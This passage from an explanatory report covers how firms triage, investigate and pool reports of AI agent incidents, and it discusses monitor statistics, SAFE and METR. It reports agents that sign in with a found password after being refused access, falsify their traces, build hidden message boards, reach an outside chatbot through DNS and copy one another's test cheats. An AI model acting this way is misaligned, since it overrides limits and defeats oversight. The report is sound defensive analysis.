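The limits of those promises became a public issue in October 2026, when news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

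ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In later coverage, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

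The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave orally was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was the job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that company policies were still developing during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept managers informed. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

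The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Nor does it show that OpenAI punished anyone for filing an incident report, because the stated dispute is about how the three handled information. The researchers say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, which is plausible, but no one has published a measure of the effect. Wang's account is the most troubling for a reporting system. If it is accurate and complete, she promptly reported her own mistake and lost her job over the same access problem. OpenAI may know facts that would change this account.

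SB 53's section on catastrophic risk protects reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company. It probably would not have covered reports to METR or Redwood Research, which are neither. An employee who shares a concern with an outside safety group therefore depends on the company's permission. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with such groups.

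A firm could write a policy before any dispute arises that names the outside bodies staff may contact, the material they may share and who can approve exceptions. If the firm promises not to punish honest mistakes, as under a just culture, the promise should also cover good-faith reports that turn out to be wrong. Someone other than the reporter's manager should decide whether an act was deliberate or reckless.

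## How to triage reports and investigate the serious ones

Serious misbehavior by agents is rare in ordinary work, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a firm's agents run 1,000,000 sessions in a year and 20 of them involve serious misbehavior. The monitor catches 90% of the serious cases, or 18. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,980 sessions, or about 1,000. Under 2% of the roughly 1,018 alerts point to serious misbehavior.

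Over 98% of the monitor's alerts are false, even though its false alarm rate is 0.1%. That rate is the share of harmless sessions that set off an alert. A manager who hears it may wrongly assume that nearly every alert is real.

### How a second source changes the odds

Before any alert, the odds that a given session is serious are about 1 to 50,000. An alert occurs in 90% of serious sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 56. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, provided it is independent of whatever set off the alert.

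For example, a second monitor might read each flagged trace more closely and confirm 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. Staff might separately report 20% of the real cases that the first monitor flagged, and only one in 1,000 of the false ones. The average results would be:

| Alerts | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts from the first monitor | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
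| Alerts the second monitor confirmed | 16.2 | 50 | 24% |
| Alerts that matched a staff report | 3.6 | 1 | 78% |

At 10 minutes per alert, the second monitor cuts the reading time from about 170 hours to 11, but dismisses about two of the 18 real cases. A matching staff report is stronger evidence, so a reviewer should read those cases first. The lack of a staff report is a poor reason to close a case, because 1.4% of the unmatched alerts are still real.

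These gains shrink if the two sources make the same mistakes. Two monitors built on the same model may wrongly flag the same harmless trace, and a worker who files a report after seeing the alert adds no new evidence.

The odds that an alert is real also depend on which agents the firm monitors. If all 20 serious cases occurred among 10,000 sessions in which agents had administrator rights, the same monitor would produce 18 real alerts and about 10 false ones in that group. So a firm can sort alerts by the agent's level of access before anyone reads them.

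### Saving the trace

The first step in triage is to save the evidence. This is possible only if the firm was already recording it, as Amazon Web Services (2026) notes in slides on preparing for AI incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping prompts, outputs, tool calls and the queries that the model sent to any document search system.

The saved copy should go somewhere the agent can't write. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that investigators should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. For example, a trace may contain text that misleads the AI model a firm uses to summarize it.

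Saving evidence comes first partly because people settle on explanations quickly, as may have happened at OpenAI on June 27. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal for dividing the work of responding, recommends preserving evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

### Deciding whether to pause the agent

Pausing makes financial sense when

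*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the agent will do further damage if it keeps running, *L* is the cost of that damage, and *C* is the cost of the pause. In the case of the finance agent that signed in to payroll as J. Osei, suppose that an afternoon's delay to the accounts would cost $2,000 and another unauthorized session in payroll could cost $200,000. The firm should then pause the agent if the chance of a repeat is above 1%. The clerk's report and the payroll system's own log put it far above that.

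An ordinary alert, with a 1.8% chance of being real, would narrowly pass the same test. But pausing for all 1,018 alerts would cost about $2 million, while a 10-minute look at each would cost about $10,000 at $60 an hour. Looking first is much cheaper unless the agent could do the damage within those 10 minutes. The firm may have to let software automatically pause agents that can delete data or move money.

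The decision itself can also be slow. Rein links to a case at OpenAI in which an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep watching, but a firm that wants a quicker stop has to decide in advance who can order one. Agents can do a lot in a few hours. METR found that in the Hugging Face incident, agents had within four hours developed a cheat that worked across the whole ExploitGym test.

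Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organization may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if it can't tell how far an incident extends. It therefore recommends assessing how well people can observe and contain AI systems. Amazon Web Services suggests documenting in business terms what each agent account could affect and writing instructions for revoking its access, starting with the most critical business functions.

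In the finance case, the firm can cancel the agent's 2 p.m. run, change Osei's password and restrict the workbook to the investigators. If the firm only suspended the agent, a working password would remain in a shared folder. Suspending every agent in the company would probably be excessive at this stage, though investigators may soon have reason to check the others.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend building ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and writing an automatically enforced policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios. Their ten practices include separate ones for collecting evidence, shutting agents down, and verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. OpenAI's restart on July 7 lacked this last step.

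### Tests that separate the four causes

Once the agent is contained, investigators can use three main tests to work out whether the cause was a mistake, misalignment, compromise or misuse.

| Test | Mistake | Misalignment | Compromise | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anything the agent read ask for the action? | No | No | Usually an outsider's text, unless the outsider altered the agent or stole its credentials | Yes, a staff member's prompt |
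| Does it recur in a clean rerun, without that text or prompt? | Often, until someone corrects the false belief | Often, even when the facts and limits are clear | Rarely | Rarely |
| Do other copies do it? | Those given the same misleading information | Those on the same model, even in different tasks | Those that read the same text or have the same alteration | Usually only those the same person used |

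No single test is decisive. Finding a hidden instruction in an invoice doesn't prove the agent followed it, so investigators need to remove the instruction and run the task again. A prompt from a colleague's account may have come from someone who stole the colleague's password.

Suppose investigators find Osei's password in the handover notes under the heading "for whoever covers payroll". They find no hidden text and no request from staff to use the password. They build a copy of the payroll system with invented salaries and run the original task 20 times. The agent signs in as Osei in 14 of the runs, so the event can be explained without an outsider. They then tell the agent that the password is only for Osei's human replacement and that it must stop if a system refuses it access. It still signs in as Osei in three of 20 runs.

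Most of the original behavior therefore looks like a mistake about permission, but the last three runs look like misalignment, because the agent broke a clear limit. The firm should record both, since a single label would hide either the badly worded notes or the agent's willingness to ignore a prohibition.

If the agent had never signed in during the first 20 reruns, its true sign-in rate could still have been as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Agents may also behave better when they recognize a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the limits of outside evaluations. Misbehavior in a rerun is therefore stronger evidence than good behavior.

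Investigators should also be slow to conclude that an agent is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone is not enough to establish misalignment, and that when researchers have followed up on concerning behavior, they have largely found benign explanations. The damage can be just as bad when the explanation is benign, so an agent that deletes a live database because it thinks it is in a test environment still needs tighter access.

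### Harm done, harm possible and what the behavior reveals

Existing guidance mostly leaves each firm to rank cases itself. NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes events, adverse events and incidents. An event is anything observable on a computer system, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence. The definition of an incident includes violations of security policy, so the payroll sign-in would probably qualify, although all the examples given involve an attacker. The guide no longer describes response procedures in detail, because they change too often and vary too much between organizations.

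The three US agencies ask organizations to set severity scores for control incidents and near misses but leave a common scale for future work. The two factors they mention are the agent's actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists evidence collection and an update to the general guide as future work. Sidhu and colleagues point out that without standard classes, firms can't easily compare how they triage. CVSS can't serve as the common scale because it rates how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

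A firm could base severity on the harm an event caused, the harm it could have caused, or what it reveals about the model. The three can give very different rankings.

| Event | Harm done | Harm possible | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent emails 400 customers the wrong price | High | High | Little |
| An agent holds a token that could delete every backup, but has not used it | None | Very high | Little |
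| An agent falsifies its log during a harmless test | None | Low | A great deal |

Harm done is the easiest measure to establish, and the firm needs it to decide whom to compensate or inform. But ranking reports by harm alone would have put the message board at OpenAI near the bottom of the list in May. The Cloud Security Alliance advises also looking at the data and resources a model could have reached. That would move the unused token to the top but still rank the falsified log low.

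METR rates incidents by what the agent's behavior reveals, using two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, and deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence. OpenAI's scale for its internal coding monitor similarly reserves the highest level for behavior such as coherent scheming. The argument for rating incidents this way is that every copy of a model may share a tendency to deceive, including copies with far more access than the one that got caught. But overreach is hard to rate, because a reviewer with 10 minutes and a partial trace can't reliably tell whether an agent knew it was breaking a limit.

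The three ratings are more useful if the firm keeps them separate. The harm done determines what to repair, the possible harm determines how fast to contain the agent, and what the behavior reveals determines how deeply to investigate and how widely to search. The highest of the three can set the case's overall priority. Averaging them would rank the falsified log too low, and multiplying them would score it zero because it did no harm.

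In the finance case, the actual harm is moderate because colleagues could see 212 salaries. The possible harm is high if Osei's account can also change bank details. The third rating should start high because the agent acted after an explicit refusal. Investigators can revise it after the reruns.

Each case then needs an owner and a deadline. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends deciding in advance whether incidents belong to the security team, the team that runs the application, the team that runs the AI platform, or a joint group. Amazon Web Services recommends giving every agent account a human owner who understands both the technology and the business. The account owner can explain what the agent was for, but someone else should decide whether it may restart, since the account owner may be under pressure to get the agent's work finished.

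A sensible deadline for containment is the next time the agent could repeat the behavior. The clerk reported at 9:40 a.m. and the agent was due to run at 2 p.m., so the firm had four hours and 20 minutes. A standard one-working-day response would have been too slow. The slides for In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) say that few organizations are prepared to respond to AI failures. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs practice exercises for organizations. An exercise with a deadline like this would show whether anybody on duty can cancel the run.

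### Why one report should start a search

An agent may pick up bad behavior from other agents' work, as well as from its training or instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the test.

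Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' code from the previous round, labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. GPT-4.1 agents cheated 9% of the time with no accepted cheat in view and 86% of the time with just one. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

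Rejecting the cheat was not enough to stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat partly gives other agents permission and partly shows them a method that works, and they can still see the method when the cheat is labeled "rejected".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. At those rates, an investigator who checked six agents next to a known cheater would expect to find two or three more cases, but would usually find none among six agents with no cheating neighbor. The gap between 44% and 2% probably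 overstates the effect of neighbors somewhat, because some networks had more cheating throughout.

A firm that confirms one serious case should therefore look first at agents that read the output, notes or shared files of the agent involved. It should then check agents on the same model doing similar work. In the finance case, investigators could search for any sign-in to a human's account from a server that runs agents. That search doesn't rely on other agents' descriptions of what they did. If a supervisor had approved the accounts and the firm had saved the session as an example of a completed job, investigators would have good reason to check the agents that later read it.

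The experiments also suggest that investigators should copy the bad example for evidence and then remove it from anything agents read, since marking it as rejected may not be enough. Starting fresh sessions may help too. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

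Warnings helped when they came early. One planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after a team-chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to two after a second warning. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A firm that warns its agents also has to correct any record that shows the violation as a success.

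These results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they can't show how often cheating starts or spreads in real companies. Cheating also didn't always spread, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Still, searching a few connected agents takes little work compared with the harm a missed outbreak could do, and agents at OpenAI did pick up one another's methods through the message board.

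### Finding the causes of one incident

Root-cause analysis works backward from an event to the conditions that made it possible. In the finance case, the agent signed in because it had found a password. The password was there because Osei had no approved way to hand over access. The payroll system accepted it because nothing stopped a human's account from being used on an agent's server. The agent went looking for another way in after it was denied access, perhaps because its instructions stressed finishing the accounts and didn't cover what to do in that situation.

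A chain like this is easy to write but hard to check. Checking is easier with agents than with pilots or nurses, because investigators can repeat the event many times and change one condition at a time. For example, they could run the task 100 times under each of four conditions and count the runs in which the agent tries to get into payroll after the refusal.

| | Original instructions | Told to stop when refused |
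|---|---|---|
| Password in the notes | 66 | 12 |
| Password removed | 31 | 4 |

Removing the password prevents that sign-in, but the agent still looks for another way in on 31 of 100 runs. The new instruction has a larger effect, and with both changes the agent still makes four attempts. The firm also needs a barrier that works whatever the agent tries, such as a rule in the payroll system that blocks human accounts on agents' servers. Someone should test that barrier too before restarting the agent. If no attempt gets through in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a firm with much to lose would want more runs.

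Real incidents can be much larger. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Reading them at 10 seconds each would take one person about 49 hours, not counting time to analyze them. Investigators will usually need AI to help sort such records, and people to check the passages the conclusions depend on.

Investigators also shouldn't wait until they finish to share urgent lessons. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery from a cyber incident now often takes weeks or months, and advise sharing lessons as soon as responders identify them. The manufacturer could tell every department on the first day to remove passwords from shared notes, long before it knew why the agent had used one.

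### Finding patterns across many incidents

Investigators can find some causes only by comparing many cases. Suppose the firm has confirmed 30 incidents in which agents used access they had not been given, and 24 of them (80%) began with a refused request. If 80% of all sessions also include a refused request, this count is no evidence that refusals contribute to the incidents.

Investigators can find out by drawing a random sample of ordinary sessions for comparison, a method that epidemiologists call a case-control study. If only 5% of ordinary sessions include a refusal, the odds of one are 24 to 6 among the incidents and 5 to 95 among the rest:

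(24 / 6) ÷ (5 / 95) = 76

Refusals would then be a very useful warning sign, and the firm could have a monitor read every session that contains one. But refusals might not cause the bad behavior, since difficult tasks may produce both. Rerunning some of those tasks with and without the refusal would help show which explanation is right.

Comparisons like this require consistent records. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification called Goals, Methods, and Failures, in which an analyst marks each suspected cause as "known" or "potential". A firm could use the same labels in its own log, so that early guesses stay in the record without later readers mistaking them for findings. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend preserving the organizational background, including design changes, approvals and assumptions about risk. Without it, the firm would miss patterns such as most incidents following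 a rushed change of permissions.

### METR's case for outside investigators

A firm can learn a lot about its own instructions and permissions, but it usually can't find out why a model tends to look for passwords. The cause may be in the model's training, which only the developer can examine, and the developer has an interest in what the investigation concludes. "How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents" proposes that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious cases. METR published it on its *Updates* page on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident.

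According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. It also wants to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, what caused the behavior (for example, whether particular training runs reinforced it), and whether the developer's planned fix would address those causes.

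A full investigation requires far more access than selected traces provide. Investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or the environments, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. Because a full investigation could take weeks or months, METR also supports narrower early investigations to establish basic facts.

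METR had much less access than this during its six days at OpenAI, and other outside work has had limits too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers can't know how many reviews with worse findings a company would veto. The reviewers expect later work to have different terms.

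One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that companies should give investigators editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, or that legislators should consider requiring them to. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, also argues for placing outside evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. It says tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident, because the behavior arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from this arrangement because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but OpenAI's published timeline supports its point about when the behavior arose.

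Companies would have to pay for staff time and computing power, and retraining a model without part of its data could be very expensive. The risk to confidentiality is harder to estimate. Outsiders with full access would see unreleased models, customers' data and security weaknesses, and attackers could steal that material from the outsiders' own systems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies may also worry that a frank report would help someone sue them.

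Working on the company's premises reduces the security risk, and some evidence suggests it can be productive. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. It is also reasonable to let a company redact trade secrets and personal data, but much harder to justify letting it choose the questions or block the conclusions, because the company could use those powers to avoid embarrassment as easily as to protect its secrets.

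Few firms that only use agents will need an investigation on this scale. The manufacturer needs a vendor that will keep the relevant records, confirm the exact model version, and say whether other customers have reported similar behavior. It has the most leverage to negotiate these terms before it signs the contract.

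## How firms could pool reports

Some agent behavior is so rare that a single firm will almost never see it twice. Suppose that agents on a certain model sign in with a colleague's password once in every 1,000,000 sessions. A firm runs 100,000 sessions a month on that model, and its staff and monitors report 5% of the cases. The firm then expects

100,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) × 0.05 = 0.005 reports a month

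or one about every 17 years. An investigator who sees a single report can easily take it for a fluke. When rare events are independent and *λ* of them are expected, the chance of at least two is 1 − *e*^(−*λ*)(1 + *λ*). For this firm, the chance of two reports in the same month is about 1 in 80,000.

Two hundred such firms would together produce an average of one report a month. The chance of at least two reports is 26% in any one month and 80% over three months.

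Members can start looking for more cases after a single report. The 200 firms run 20 million sessions a month, which would include about 20 cases, nearly all unreported. If the first report led every member to search its stored traces, and the searches caught 80% of cases, the members would find about 16 from that month alone. Each would only have to send back how many sessions it searched and how many cases it confirmed. The pool could also use those two numbers to calculate the rate of cases per session, which public incident databases can't provide.

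### What breaks the calculation

The calculation depends on three assumptions that won't be quite true: the events are independent, analysts can match two descriptions of the same behavior, and all 200 firms run the same model.

Real cases come in clusters. All 20 of the visa applications, for example, came from Anthropic's own tests, so they are weak evidence about other firms' agents. A pool should therefore count the firms that have seen a behavior as well as the reports. Clustering can also make detection faster than the formula suggests, because many customers may see a change in the same week if a vendor's update alters how a model behaves.

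Poor matching is a bigger problem. If staff describe the sign-in in four equally common ways, and analysts match only reports that use the same description, the chance of a match in a month falls from 26% to 10%. If only a quarter of the firms run the model, the chance falls below 3%. Even firms that run the same model may give their agents different instructions and permissions, and agents without access to passwords can't misuse them.

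Analysts can also match reports too freely and get too many false matches. If each of the 200 firms sends 50 reports a month about all kinds of odd behavior, the pool will receive 10,000 reports, or about 50 million pairs. Software that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce 50 false matches a month, while the password behavior would produce an average of one true match every two months. A match is only a reason to ask both firms for more detail, and the pool needs staff with time to do that.

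### Seven choices and nine industries

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes reporting systems by seven design choices. The last column of the table is an inference about what would suit a pool of firms that run agents.

| Dimension | Options | For a pool of agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning |
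| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Firms submit; a body that doesn't regulate them receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security together, because the cause is often unclear at first |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All four |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary to join, with duties for members |
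| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that analysts can ask questions |
| What happens afterward | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing, with general lessons made public |

A "situation" is a hazard that has been exposed to the outside world. A password in an old spreadsheet is a hazard, and giving an agent access to the spreadsheet creates a situation. If the agent tries the password and the payroll system blocks the attempt, the firm has had a near miss.

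Wei and Heim then looked at how nine American industries had made these choices: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. Regulators generally run the accountability systems. Regulators can be reluctant to collect reports that might make their own work look bad, which is another reason to let a different body collect voluntary reports.

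Information about an incident is usually scattered, so several industries collect reports from many kinds of people. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If customers of AI products behave the same way, the company that sells an accounting agent will hear about failures that the developer of the underlying model does not, and a pool of only model developers would miss those failures.

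Some industries filter reports at each level. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects a country to have its own national reporting system before it joins the international one. A pool for AI agent incidents could require members to triage their own reports and send on only those that might matter elsewhere. This would cut the 10,000 monthly reports to a number people could read.

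The most discouraging example is rail, where the Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's confidential reporting system and had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted operator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to attract most companies. If the same share of the 200 firms joined an agent pool, it would have about six members and roughly a 1 in 2,300 chance of two reports in a month. AI companies may be even harder to recruit, because they compete intensely and guard technical details, and most of their staff lack the unions that help run some of aviation's other programs.

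These comparisons can show which designs are common and where some failed. Wei and Heim did not estimate whether a reporting system for AI would be worth its cost.

### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a detailed public plan for pooling reports about agents. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other companies published it on August 4, 2026, as a request for comments, a draft that anyone may criticize or propose changes to. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had launched eight days earlier. By August 4, the alliance had more than 120 members, including Visa, BlackRock and Capital One, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

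SAFE would be open to companies that deploy agents, AI developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of event that members would agree to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorization.
- It breaches confidential information.
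- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

Members would also report "certain near misses". Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and a belief that the environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. Anthropic's three break-ins would therefore have been reportable from the start, whatever the company thought had caused them.

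The list focuses on break-ins, though. The deletion of PocketOS's own database might not qualify, since the main harm was destruction inside the firm. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May 2026 was on OpenAI's own server, so it would probably have qualified only as a near miss. A pool meant to give early warnings needs a clear rule for which near misses firms should send, and public accounts of SAFE give the least detail on this part.

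After a reportable event, members would preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, traces, tool calls, permissions and credentials, and records of human approvals. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software that surrounds the model and records what the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison holds only if the agent can't affect the recording, but some of OpenAI's agents put false results in their traces. Members should also record which credential an agent used without storing the secret itself, because storing it would make the evidence file a target for theft.

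The deadlines come in stages:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive adds that the 30-day report is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, which could excuse a lot. But staging the reports makes sense, because a company rarely knows the cause of an incident after four days.

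If these periods begin when a company recognizes an incident, they would have changed little at OpenAI, where most of the delay came before recognition. SAFE could have helped more in those earlier weeks. If another company had already reported agents leaving notes for one another in a package store, OpenAI's responders might have taken the June alert more seriously.

Under the Linux Foundation's draft *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE's analysts would look for controls that fail repeatedly across models, tools, monitoring, human operations and suppliers. They could publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for other organizations to reuse. The draft calls for independent governance, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers."

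The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over responsibility for the alliance from Nvidia on September 2. The Stack noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined. SAFE was still a request for comments at that point, according to Virtualization Review (2026) and the alliance's own site (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*), so there is no record yet of what members would report in practice.

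### What critics say SAFE lacks

SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, and the main public criticisms concern what it leaves out. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once entered a corner of controlled airspace without clearance after another transmission blocked part of a controller's instruction. He reported it because NASA had no power to punish anyone and no commercial interest in the result. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Accascina argues that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since reports would go to a body built around the participating companies.

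Accascina proposes that public institutions help define incidents and distribute lessons from the beginning, because SAFE's first members will otherwise choose categories that suit themselves. Accascina doesn't want a government body to run SAFE. Reports would stay confidential and closed to outsiders, but lessons would be public by default, with narrow exceptions that expire. The company involved could correct errors but could not decide alone whether publication was safe.

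A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity, which lawmakers would be unlikely to offer AI companies after the summer's break-ins. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see a plane go off course whether or not the pilot reports it, while outsiders mostly learn about agents from the companies that run them. Accascina conceded the point but said SAFE would at least create a common record, which does not exist now.

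TinyFish (2026), a technology company's newsletter, makes a similar comparison and notes that the SAFE draft lists de-identification as a principle but has no working procedure for it, and that members would get no protection from penalties. It also warns that the evidence list could determine which incidents are visible, because a firm that keeps no traces has nothing to submit. That would be a poor result for smaller operators. SAFE should accept short descriptions from firms without traces, because these can still prompt a search at firms that have them.

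Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But companies can support a draft without giving anything up, and given the railroads' example, it may be better to wait and see which companies file reports.

### The exchanges that already exist

The members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 and have been sharing information since. The Forum described the arrangement in an issue brief of May 12, 2026. Members may share three kinds of information: exploitable flaws in frontier models, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including autonomy. They may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving monitors or preparing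 for incidents.

An agent's habit of using passwords it finds might fit the first or third category. But the firm that discovers the habit is usually a customer, and customers are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announces a plan to try sharing with nonmembers, starting with other frontier AI companies.

The brief states that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gives no examples and no count of what each member contributed. Events in the summer of 2026 partly test that claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, yet Anthropic began searching its old test runs only after OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21. OpenAI's responders had known about the agents' message board since June 27. The companies may have exchanged warnings, but their published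 accounts don't mention any.

MITRE, which runs the CVE program, opened an AI incident-sharing program in 2024. Organizations submit incidents through a form, and a group of trusted contributors receives anonymized versions. The program grew out of MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI, so it is better suited to attacks, such as a doctored invoice, than to incidents where an agent misbehaves without an attacker. MITRE does not appear to publish how many incidents each contributor submits.

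Cybersecurity also has sector exchanges, known as information sharing and analysis centers, in which banks, hospitals or power companies warn others in their industry about attacks. These exchanges already have rules on who may see a warning, and members trust their staff. Much of what they share is easy to act on. If one bank sends the address of a malicious server, the others can block it within minutes. A pool could treat the text of a prompt injection in much the same way. An agent's tendency to work around refusals is harder to block, and it comes from a model that banks, hospitals and manufacturers may all use. Sector exchanges could collect reports of such behavior, but they would have to compare them with reports from other sectors.

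These exchanges can have many members and still depend on one or two of them for most contributions. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated exchange fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, after a major contributor stopped sharing.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route each report of an AI flaw to every developer it affects. They write that researchers who find a flaw now often tell only one developer or none. The center would solve the problem of whom to tell, while SAFE is meant to find patterns, and a pool for agent reports needs someone to do both.

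### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Anyone who sues a company could demand the records it keeps for SAFE, as TinyFish points out. The draft doesn't prevent this, since under it "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." Government officials can also subpoena documents, as Alabama has done with OpenAI, and they could subpoena the exchange as well as its members.

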